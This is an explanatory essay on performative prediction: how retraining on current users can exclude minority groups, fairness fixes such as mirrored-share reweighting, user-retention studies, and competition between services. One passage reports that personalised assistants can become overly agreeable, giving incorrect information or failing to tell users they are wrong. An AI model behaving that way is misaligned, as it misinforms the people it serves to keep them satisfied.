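Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, looked for fairness methods that also let repeated retraining settle. They warn that robust training may never settle. In their example, one group has the value 1 and the other −1, and the model's single estimate swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. The estimate swings because they fit each new model to the reweighting that was worst for the previous one. If the operator instead solves the full robust training problem in each round, the estimate goes straight to 0 and stays there.

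One of their own methods adds a penalty for each group's squared loss. With $R_k$ for group $k$'s average loss and $\rho$ for the strength of the penalty, the operator minimises

$$\sum_k p_k\left(R_k+\rho R_k^2\right).$$

A second version squares each example's loss instead, so it needs no group labels. However, squaring makes no difference if every loss is 0 or 1. A third version gives each group extra weight based on its loss in the previous round.

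In the two-group example, the first method reduces the gap between the groups but doesn't reverse it. When A has 60% of the users, a penalty of strength 5 cuts A's lead from 4.0 to 2.5 percentage points, so A still grows, but more slowly. This holds at any strength because the operator still minimises an average weighted by the groups' shares, now of $R_k+\rho R_k^2$ instead of $R_k$. The convexity argument therefore still applies, and A's lead never shrinks as A grows. With equal arrivals, however, slowing the feedback makes the even split stable once the strength exceeds about 3.

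Jin and colleagues prove that their methods converge if the population responds weakly enough to the model. This condition also guarantees only one possible outcome, so the proof doesn't cover cases like the original two-group example, where either group can take over. A stronger penalty makes the condition harder to meet. In their simulations of users leaving, larger penalties generally reduced the accuracy gap and the imbalance in shares. But the rule for users' behavior gave every group a minimum share, 2% in one experiment and 10% in another, so no group could disappear under any method.

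### Training as if the shares were reversed

None of these methods actively returns the population to a chosen mix. Saig and Rosenfeld propose one that does. Suppose an oracle classifier has an equilibrium at shares $p^*$, with every group present. The operator can make it stable by training as if the current shares were

$$2p^*-p$$

instead of $p$. This is the mirror image of the current mix on the other side of the target. If the target is an even split and A has 60% of the users, the operator trains as if A had 40%. B then gets the advantage that normally goes to the larger group, and its share grows.

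The proof reuses the accuracy curve $f$, which has its minimum at $p^*$. Under ordinary training, the population moves in the direction that increases $f(p)$. With the mirrored shares, it moves in the direction that increases $-f(2p^*-p)$, which has its maximum at $p^*$.

The operator can change the effective shares by weighting examples. Group $k$ makes up a fraction $p_k$ of the data and should count as $2p_k^*-p_k$, so each of its examples needs the weight

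$$w_k=\frac{2p_k^*-p_k}{p_k}.$$

When A has 60% of the users and B has 40%, the weight is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for A and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for B. Saig and Rosenfeld print the fraction upside down. An operator who used the printed weights would train as if A had about 77% of the users, which would speed up B's disappearance.

The next table compares the methods in the two-group example when A has 60% of the users and nobody arrives from outside.

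| Training method | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall accuracy | What happens to A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 94.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% | It rises |
| Squared-loss penalty, strength 5 | 94.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% | It rises more slowly |
| Lowest worst-group error | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | It stays at 60% |
| Mirrored shares | 90.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | It falls towards 50% |

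Mirroring lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at first, and this loss disappears as the population approaches the even split. Until then, the operator deliberately serves the larger group worse than the smaller one, which might be hard to explain to the larger group's members.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on the original and mirrored photographs from CIFAR-10, with an even split as the target. The method kept both groups in the simulation, even though the proof didn't cover the neural network, which was not an oracle classifier. Each group therefore kept the 0.9 percentage points of accuracy it gains from the other's presence.

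### What the operator needs to know

The operator needs a group label for every training example and an estimate of the equilibrium $p^*$. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the right target followed from symmetry between the groups. Real groups are rarely symmetric, and a wrong target has a large effect. With the noisier group B, the equilibrium is at 25% A. If the operator assumes an even split, the population settles at 75% A, the only mix whose mirrored shares equal the true equilibrium. In the two-group example, the final mix is always twice as far from the equilibrium as the target is.

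An operator who knew the equilibrium could use this effect to maintain a different mix of users. For example, to keep the noisier group B at half the users, the operator could set a target of 37.5% A. When A had 50% of the users, the operator would then train as if A had 25%, and both groups would have an accuracy of about 87%.

The formula can also give impossible shares. If the target is 25% A, the mirrored share is negative whenever A has more than half the users, so the operator would first have to shrink A in some other way, such as training on B alone.

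When a group is very small, its examples need large weights. If B has 5% of the users and the target is an even split, each B example gets a weight of 19 and each A example about 0.05. In a sample of 1,000, nearly all the weight is then on 50 people, so the average is roughly as precise as one from 55 equally weighted examples. Training a neural network repeatedly on the same few photographs is also no substitute for using new ones. The method is therefore much easier to use before a group has nearly disappeared.

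The information about shares must also be reasonably recent. If A has already shrunk but the operator still trains to counter its earlier lead, A's share can fall below the target. By Alboszta and Miękisz's limit for delays, the even split in the two-group example becomes unstable if the data are more than about 16 time units old. At one invitation per 50 correct predictions, that is almost nine months.

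Errors can also be hard to measure. A lender, for instance, sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi and Valera, 2026) shows that retraining on these cases alone can mislead the lender and undermine the usual guarantees that retraining will settle. The paper proposes a robust method that stays within a bounded distance of the correct stable model. In lending experiments that included a fairness penalty, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every applicant's outcome.

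### Planning for future users

An operator could also choose each model according to the population it will create. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) studies this for platforms that need both viewers and creators, such as video services. Viewers stay if they like what the platform recommends, creators stay if enough people see their work, and a larger group of creators produces better videos. A "greedy" platform always recommends what viewers would like most now. This can drive away creators whose work would have improved if their group had grown.

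The proposed look-ahead policy estimates how many viewers and creators each set of recommendations would lead to, and chooses the set with the highest viewer satisfaction at those numbers. In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of creators, it kept more creators than the greedy policy and produced higher total satisfaction. Recommending all creators equally kept the most creators, but satisfied viewers less than the look-ahead policy did.

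The advantage was smaller in a simulation based on viewing data from 1,411 people and 3,326 videos. The greedy policy did better than recommending everyone equally, and a blend of 60% look-ahead and 40% greedy did best. Kiyohara and colleagues also prove that the greedy policy is best when all the relationships are linear and growth improves every group of creators equally.

Looking ahead helps small groups in this model because viewers benefit from a variety of creators, but it doesn't protect a group that adds nothing for anyone else. In the two-group example, an operator who cared only about the eventual accuracy for its remaining users would choose a single group with 98% accuracy over an even split with 93%.

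### When is it worth keeping every group?

Saig and Rosenfeld regard coexistence as neither good nor bad in itself. Exclusion may be appropriate for competing technical standards, but a recommendation platform may want a varied audience and varied content. They still argue that learning systems in social settings need some form of conservation, similar to the protection of species.

The answer depends partly on what happens to the people who leave. In the two-group example with 60% A, worst-group training gives everyone an accuracy of 93%. If B leaves instead, A's accuracy rises to 98%. Suppose B's members then use another service with accuracy $x$. The original users are better off on average without coexistence if

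$$0.6\times0.98+0.4x>0.93,$$

which means that $x$ must be above 85.5%. If B's members can easily find a service that good, keeping them costs A more than it gains for B. If the alternative is to do without speech recognition altogether, the case for keeping them is much stronger.

An average may be the wrong measure. Hashimoto and colleagues base their approach on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. They note the standard objections, including that his principle is extremely risk-averse and that it concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of particular people or communities. They also mention an alternative that adds up everyone's welfare but gives more weight to improvements for badly served people. Under that rule, a large enough gain for A could outweigh a small loss for B.

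Operators may also be able to avoid the choice by using a separate model for each group, if they can tell which group a user belongs to when making a prediction. In the two-group example, this gives both groups an accuracy of 98%. The mirrored-shares method needs group labels only for training, so it may still be useful when the operator can't identify a new user's group. Separate models can also lose the benefit of pooled data seen in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

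Someone also has to choose which mix of users to preserve. Zhang and colleagues use the ratio of arrivals, but arrivals may already reflect a bad reputation or years of advertising to one group. If the operator freezes the shares, the mix depends on when it starts. If B had 40% of the users at launch and has 10% when worst-group training starts, its accuracy recovers immediately, but without new arrivals its share stays at 10%.

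## How well does the model describe services in use?

The theory assumes that people stay with a service, or recommend it, depending on how accurately it works for them. Hashimoto and colleagues tried to measure this behaviour in 2018 with an autocomplete tool. Researchers have since studied how people react to speech recognition errors and where they adopt AI tools.

### An experiment with autocomplete

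Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems for tweets in two dialects, African-American English and what they called Standard-American English. Each system was a bigram model, which suggests the next word from the previous word alone. They trained ten models on a collection of 366,361 tweets, five by ordinary training and five by robust training. Robust training gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses. For each method, African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets.

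The researchers then collected 1,000 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. For each response, a worker copied out ten tweets in one dialect using one model's suggestions, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using such a system. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the fraction willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

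The answers show that the workers noticed the difference between the models, but are weak evidence about who would leave a real service. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect regardless of which one the worker spoke, and paid the workers to copy other people's tweets. Saying no after ten tweets is also different from giving up a tool one has chosen.

The long-run results came from a simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues fitted curves to the survey answers and put those curves into their equation for retained users and newcomers. They never retrained a model on data from the workers who said they would stay. Their fitting method also allows only curves that never switch between rising and falling, so the simulation couldn't have shown a group doing best in a mixed population.

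Small differences in the answers produce large differences in group size in such a simulation. With constant arrivals, a group that keeps 70% of its members each round settles at 3.3 times the number who join per round. If it keeps 85%, it settles at 6.7 times that number, or twice as many users. An estimate of 70% from 50 workers has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and an error of that size in either direction would change the first figure to 2.7 or 4.3.

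The workers' comments also suggested that they cared more about whether the tool could complete slang than whether it could complete common words, a difference the training loss didn't reflect. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as a slight mismatch between their loss and people's satisfaction, and think it probably explains why the minority group was so satisfied under robust training.

### Different reactions to the same errors

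Wenzel et al. (2023) tested whether Black and white users react to errors in the same way. They had 108 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, try what appeared to be a new voice assistant, though the researchers were choosing its replies. About 7% of the replies were wrong for half the participants and about 36% for the rest. Black participants rated the assistant 5.30 on average when it made few errors and 4.46 when it made many. White participants rated it 4.77 and 5.06, a difference that was not statistically significant.

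If ratings predict who stays, the model may need retention functions with different slopes for different groups. Two groups still cannot coexist stably under an oracle classifier, but Saig and Rosenfeld's theorem does not cover three or more groups with different slopes.

The experiment measured participants' ratings, not whether they stopped using a service. Participants also had to be using voice technology at least several times a week already, which excluded anyone who had given it up because of errors.

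Some users adapt instead of leaving. In a diary study, *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive*, African American participants changed the way they spoke so that speech recognition would understand them. Such changes violate the assumption that each group's data come from a fixed distribution. They can also hide the problem from the operator, because the recordings contain less of the dialect even though nobody has left, and accuracy on them overstates how well the speech recognizer handles the way people normally talk.

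### Adoption and error rates in the field

The field data on AI tools in general measure adoption. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's usage data from 147 countries. In countries whose main language has little digital text, 9.9% of working-age people used AI tools in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of this gap reflects differences in income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that language reduced the share of users by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the 9.9% share.

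The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38% for the relative effect. Two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. The researchers also classified whole countries by their dominant national language, so Nigeria counts as high-resource and South Africa as low-resource, although people in both speak many languages.

Between 2024 and 2025, usage rose by 17% in the low-resource countries and 23% in the others. The early stages of exclusion from a growing service could look like this, with a group's number of users rising while its share of all users falls. But the adjusted gap didn't change significantly, and one year is a short time to detect a trend. The data also don't show whether non-users tried the tools and gave them up or never started.

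*The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that adoption in Asia accelerated in the first quarter of the year, and attributes this partly to better performance in Asian languages. The attribution is Microsoft's interpretation of its usage data. If it is right, accuracy affects who joins as well as who leaves, and newcomers don't arrive at the constant rate that the simplest models assume.

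*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. It measured the word error rate, roughly the fraction of words a system gets wrong. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-served minority accent ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the datasets. The gap declined significantly over time in only two of the eight, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. The error rate on a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next, while the systems remained reliable for mainstream US English.

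A feedback loop could produce a similar pattern, but these systems came from different developers, and the study has no data on users. Metzger and colleagues instead point to the tests that developers use. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took any account of accent variety, so accuracy for some speakers could drop sharply in a new system without its developers noticing. An accuracy gap can therefore last for years, or widen, even if no users leave.

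None of these studies tracks whether users with a particular accent, dialect or language leave a service as it is repeatedly retrained. Such field evidence appears to be missing for both chat assistants and speech recognition. An operator could collect it by measuring every version's accuracy for each group and comparing how many users leave. Releasing a new version to some users earlier than others would help separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of prices, advertising and rival products.

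### Training on more than current users

The theory assumes that the operator trains each model only on current users. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024), which studies users who choose strategically among several services, calls this "memoryless" retraining and describes it as a poor fit for that setting. The paper models services that also use past data.

In the two-group example, training partly on old data slows B's exclusion but doesn't prevent it. Suppose half the training data always come from an archive of the first users, 60% of whom belonged to A. A's share of users then takes about 47 units of time to reach 99%, compared with 32 when the operator trains only on current users. The final model is also 85.2% accurate for B instead of 78%, so members of B who return get a better service.

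An archive can also change which group survives. If only 20% of the archived data came from A, then even when A had 60% of the users, the operator would in effect be training on a population that was 40% A. The model would then favor B, and A would shrink. A would survive only if it started with more than 80% of the users.

Chat assistants have depended less on data from current users. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), recent progress in AI came from large-scale pretraining followed by fine-tuning on human examples and preferences. An assistant may therefore work badly in a language because its developers had little text in it, even if user feedback played no part.

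The same paper proposes training assistants on their conversations with users, which would make the assistants fit the theory more closely. One method rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up message, then trains the model to prefer the new version. Another generates several answers and ranks them using what is known about the user. This ranking could also reduce competition between groups, because the model could learn to answer the same request differently for different people, as a rich enough class of models can.

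But a personalised assistant doesn't necessarily give more accurate answers. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* explains that an overly agreeable assistant may give incorrect information or not tell users when they are wrong. If people like being agreed with, they may stay with an assistant that misinforms them, and an operator that trains for satisfaction would have little reason to fix the problem.

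### Overlapping groups and users who can't leave

People with the same minority accent differ in age, region and habits, which may also affect accuracy. Suppose a recogniser that never changes is 90% accurate for younger speakers of the accent and 70% for older ones, and the two groups start out equal in number. Average accuracy for the accent is then 80%. Under the replicator equation, younger speakers outnumber older ones by more than seven to one after ten units of time, which raises the average to almost 88%. If the recogniser is 95% accurate for everyone else, the accent's share of users falls throughout, even though an auditor who looked only at accuracy would see steady improvement.

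In the theory's terms, speakers with this accent aren't a single group, because the mix of younger and older speakers changes. The theorem applies only to the finer groups. Where to stop dividing people is partly a matter of judgement, and finer divisions make it more likely that some groups share a best model.

People can also stop using a service for some tasks but keep using it for others. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* allows a "group" to be a type of task, because people may use a service only for tasks that it already does well. Someone might keep a voice assistant for setting timers but stop using it to dictate messages. The operator would still have the same number of users but would lose the recordings it most needed.

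Other users have to stay. Suppose members of B always make up at least 5% of users because some of them need the service for work. If A makes up the other 95%, the most accurate model for that mix is only about 80% accurate for B. B never disappears, so an operator who tracked only departures would see no sign of a problem.

### Rival services

People who leave one service often join another. In the two-group example, suppose A's members all use one service and B's all use another, and each service retrains on its own users. Each model then fits a single group, and everyone gets 98% accuracy. Each service has only one group left, as competitive exclusion predicts, but both groups are better served than if they shared one service.

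*Emergent specialization* proves that a sorted state like this is stable if every group is strictly better off with its present service than with any other, and if each service has a unique best model for its users. According to the paper's abstract, stable outcomes of this kind are always sorted, but the theorems allow a group to remain divided among several services if each already uses the ideal model for that group. This exception is unlikely to matter much in practice, because a slight change in the data can destroy the balance.

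Sorting doesn't guarantee that every group is well served. In the paper's example with three groups and two services, the total loss can settle far above its lowest possible level. In the numerical version below, each service gives all its users a single number, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that number and their group's ideal.

| Group | Share of people | Ideal number | Loss in the best arrangement | Loss in another stable arrangement |
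|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large group | 45% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second large group | 45% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Small group | 10% | 6 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Average | | | 0.225 | 2.05 |

In the best arrangement, the two large groups share a service that offers 0.5, and the small group has the other to itself. In the worse one, the first large group has its own service, while the second shares with the small group and gets about 1.9. The second large group won't move, because switching would raise its loss from 0.83 to 1. The small group has no better option, so it stays with a service that is very inaccurate for it. (The paper prints a number for the shared service that is below both groups' ideals, which can't be the best choice, but its conclusion is correct.)

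Adding services usually reduces the total loss. In one simulation, the researchers started with 50 groups and two services, then repeatedly split a randomly chosen service into two copies and let users sort themselves again. Average loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off. The paper leaves open how much data a new service needs before it can compete, and a small group may not supply enough.

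### When rivals choose the same model

Services may also choose models to gain market share. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes platforms that choose from a fixed set of generative models, and users who go to whichever platform serves them best. Each platform tries to maximise the number of users it attracts, weighted by the quality they receive. One example has two platforms and two equally common types of user.

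| Model | Quality for the first type | Quality for the second type |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3, added later | 0.91 | 0.77 |

When only the first two models are available, each platform chooses a different one, and users receive an average quality of 0.85. When the third becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. Quality rises slightly for the first type of user but falls from 0.80 to 0.77 for the second. Wei and colleagues describe this as a sacrifice of minority types, although each type makes up half the users in this example.

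The same rule can leave a true minority without a suitable service. Suppose two platforms must each choose either A's or B's ideal model from the two-group example, and A has 60% of the users. If both choose A's model, they split the users equally and each gets a payoff of 0.45. A platform that switched to B's model would attract all of B but lose all of A, and its payoff would drop to 0.39. Both therefore keep A's model, and members of B get 78% accuracy on either platform. A third platform would choose B's model, because its payoff would be 0.39, compared with 0.30 if all three used A's.

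### Specialised services and general quality

*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulated rival predictors that learn from the users who choose them. Each predictor started with a small random sample, added an example whenever a user chose it, and kept all its data. The more reliably users chose a predictor that was correct for them, the more the predictors specialised. When four neural networks competed to recognise five hand postures, three came to specialise in one posture each and the fourth in two. Keeping past data didn't prevent this, but the paper's theorems suggest that larger initial samples can reduce the harm from specialisation.

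Specialisation made the predictors less accurate for the population as a whole, though users can still be better served. In the two-group example, services that each specialise in one group are 98% accurate for their own users, but each would be only 88% accurate for an equal mix of both groups. A compromise between the two services would be 93% accurate for everyone. Specialisation therefore harms people who can't find the service that suits them, even though it helps those who can.

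Too many competing predictors can also reduce the quality that users experience. In the posture data, predictors that copied the nearest example served users best when there were 16 of them. The total number of users was fixed, so with more predictors, each had fewer examples. *Emergent specialization* ignores sample size in its theory, so there an additional service can't raise the lowest achievable total loss. Ginart and colleagues also proved that an intermediate number of predictors is best under certain conditions. In their numerical illustration, this happens if users are between about 1.9 and 7.2 times as likely to choose a predictor that is right as one that is wrong.

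Habit can make specialisation worse. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assume that a user goes to a favorite platform with some fixed probability, whatever its quality, and otherwise chooses the most accurate one. They prove that if this probability is at least one-half, there are markets in which a service ends up with an arbitrarily high average loss over the whole population, even though one model could serve everyone well. The service never arrives at that model because it learns mainly from its regular users.

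The proposed remedy is "probing", in which a service also trains on its rivals' predictions for people who don't use it. This works, for instance, if the service can learn from a known market leader or from a majority of rivals that perform well for the whole population. If no single model suits everyone, probing makes the service less accurate for its existing users. In the two-group example, a service used only by group A could raise its accuracy for an equal mix of both groups from 88% to 93%, but its accuracy for existing users would fall from 98% to 93%.

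### When users stay and the model still fails

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that don't depend on users leaving. In its model, users adapt strategically to an AI system that shares their goal and receives their prompts, but has incomplete information about what they want. The developer retrains "greedily", making the best use of existing data without trying other options to learn more.

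They find that the system can settle on an outcome that isn't the best available because it never explores enough to find the better one. This happens with positive probability in every case of their model. In some cases, retraining also leaves the system strictly worse than it was at the start. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, by contrast, accuracy on current users never falls.

In speech recognition, for example, speakers might learn to avoid words that an early model misheard. Later recordings would then contain few examples of those words, so retraining would give the model little chance to learn them. Every speaker might still use the service, so bringing back former users or balancing the groups wouldn't solve the problem. The operator would need to ask people to say the avoided words.
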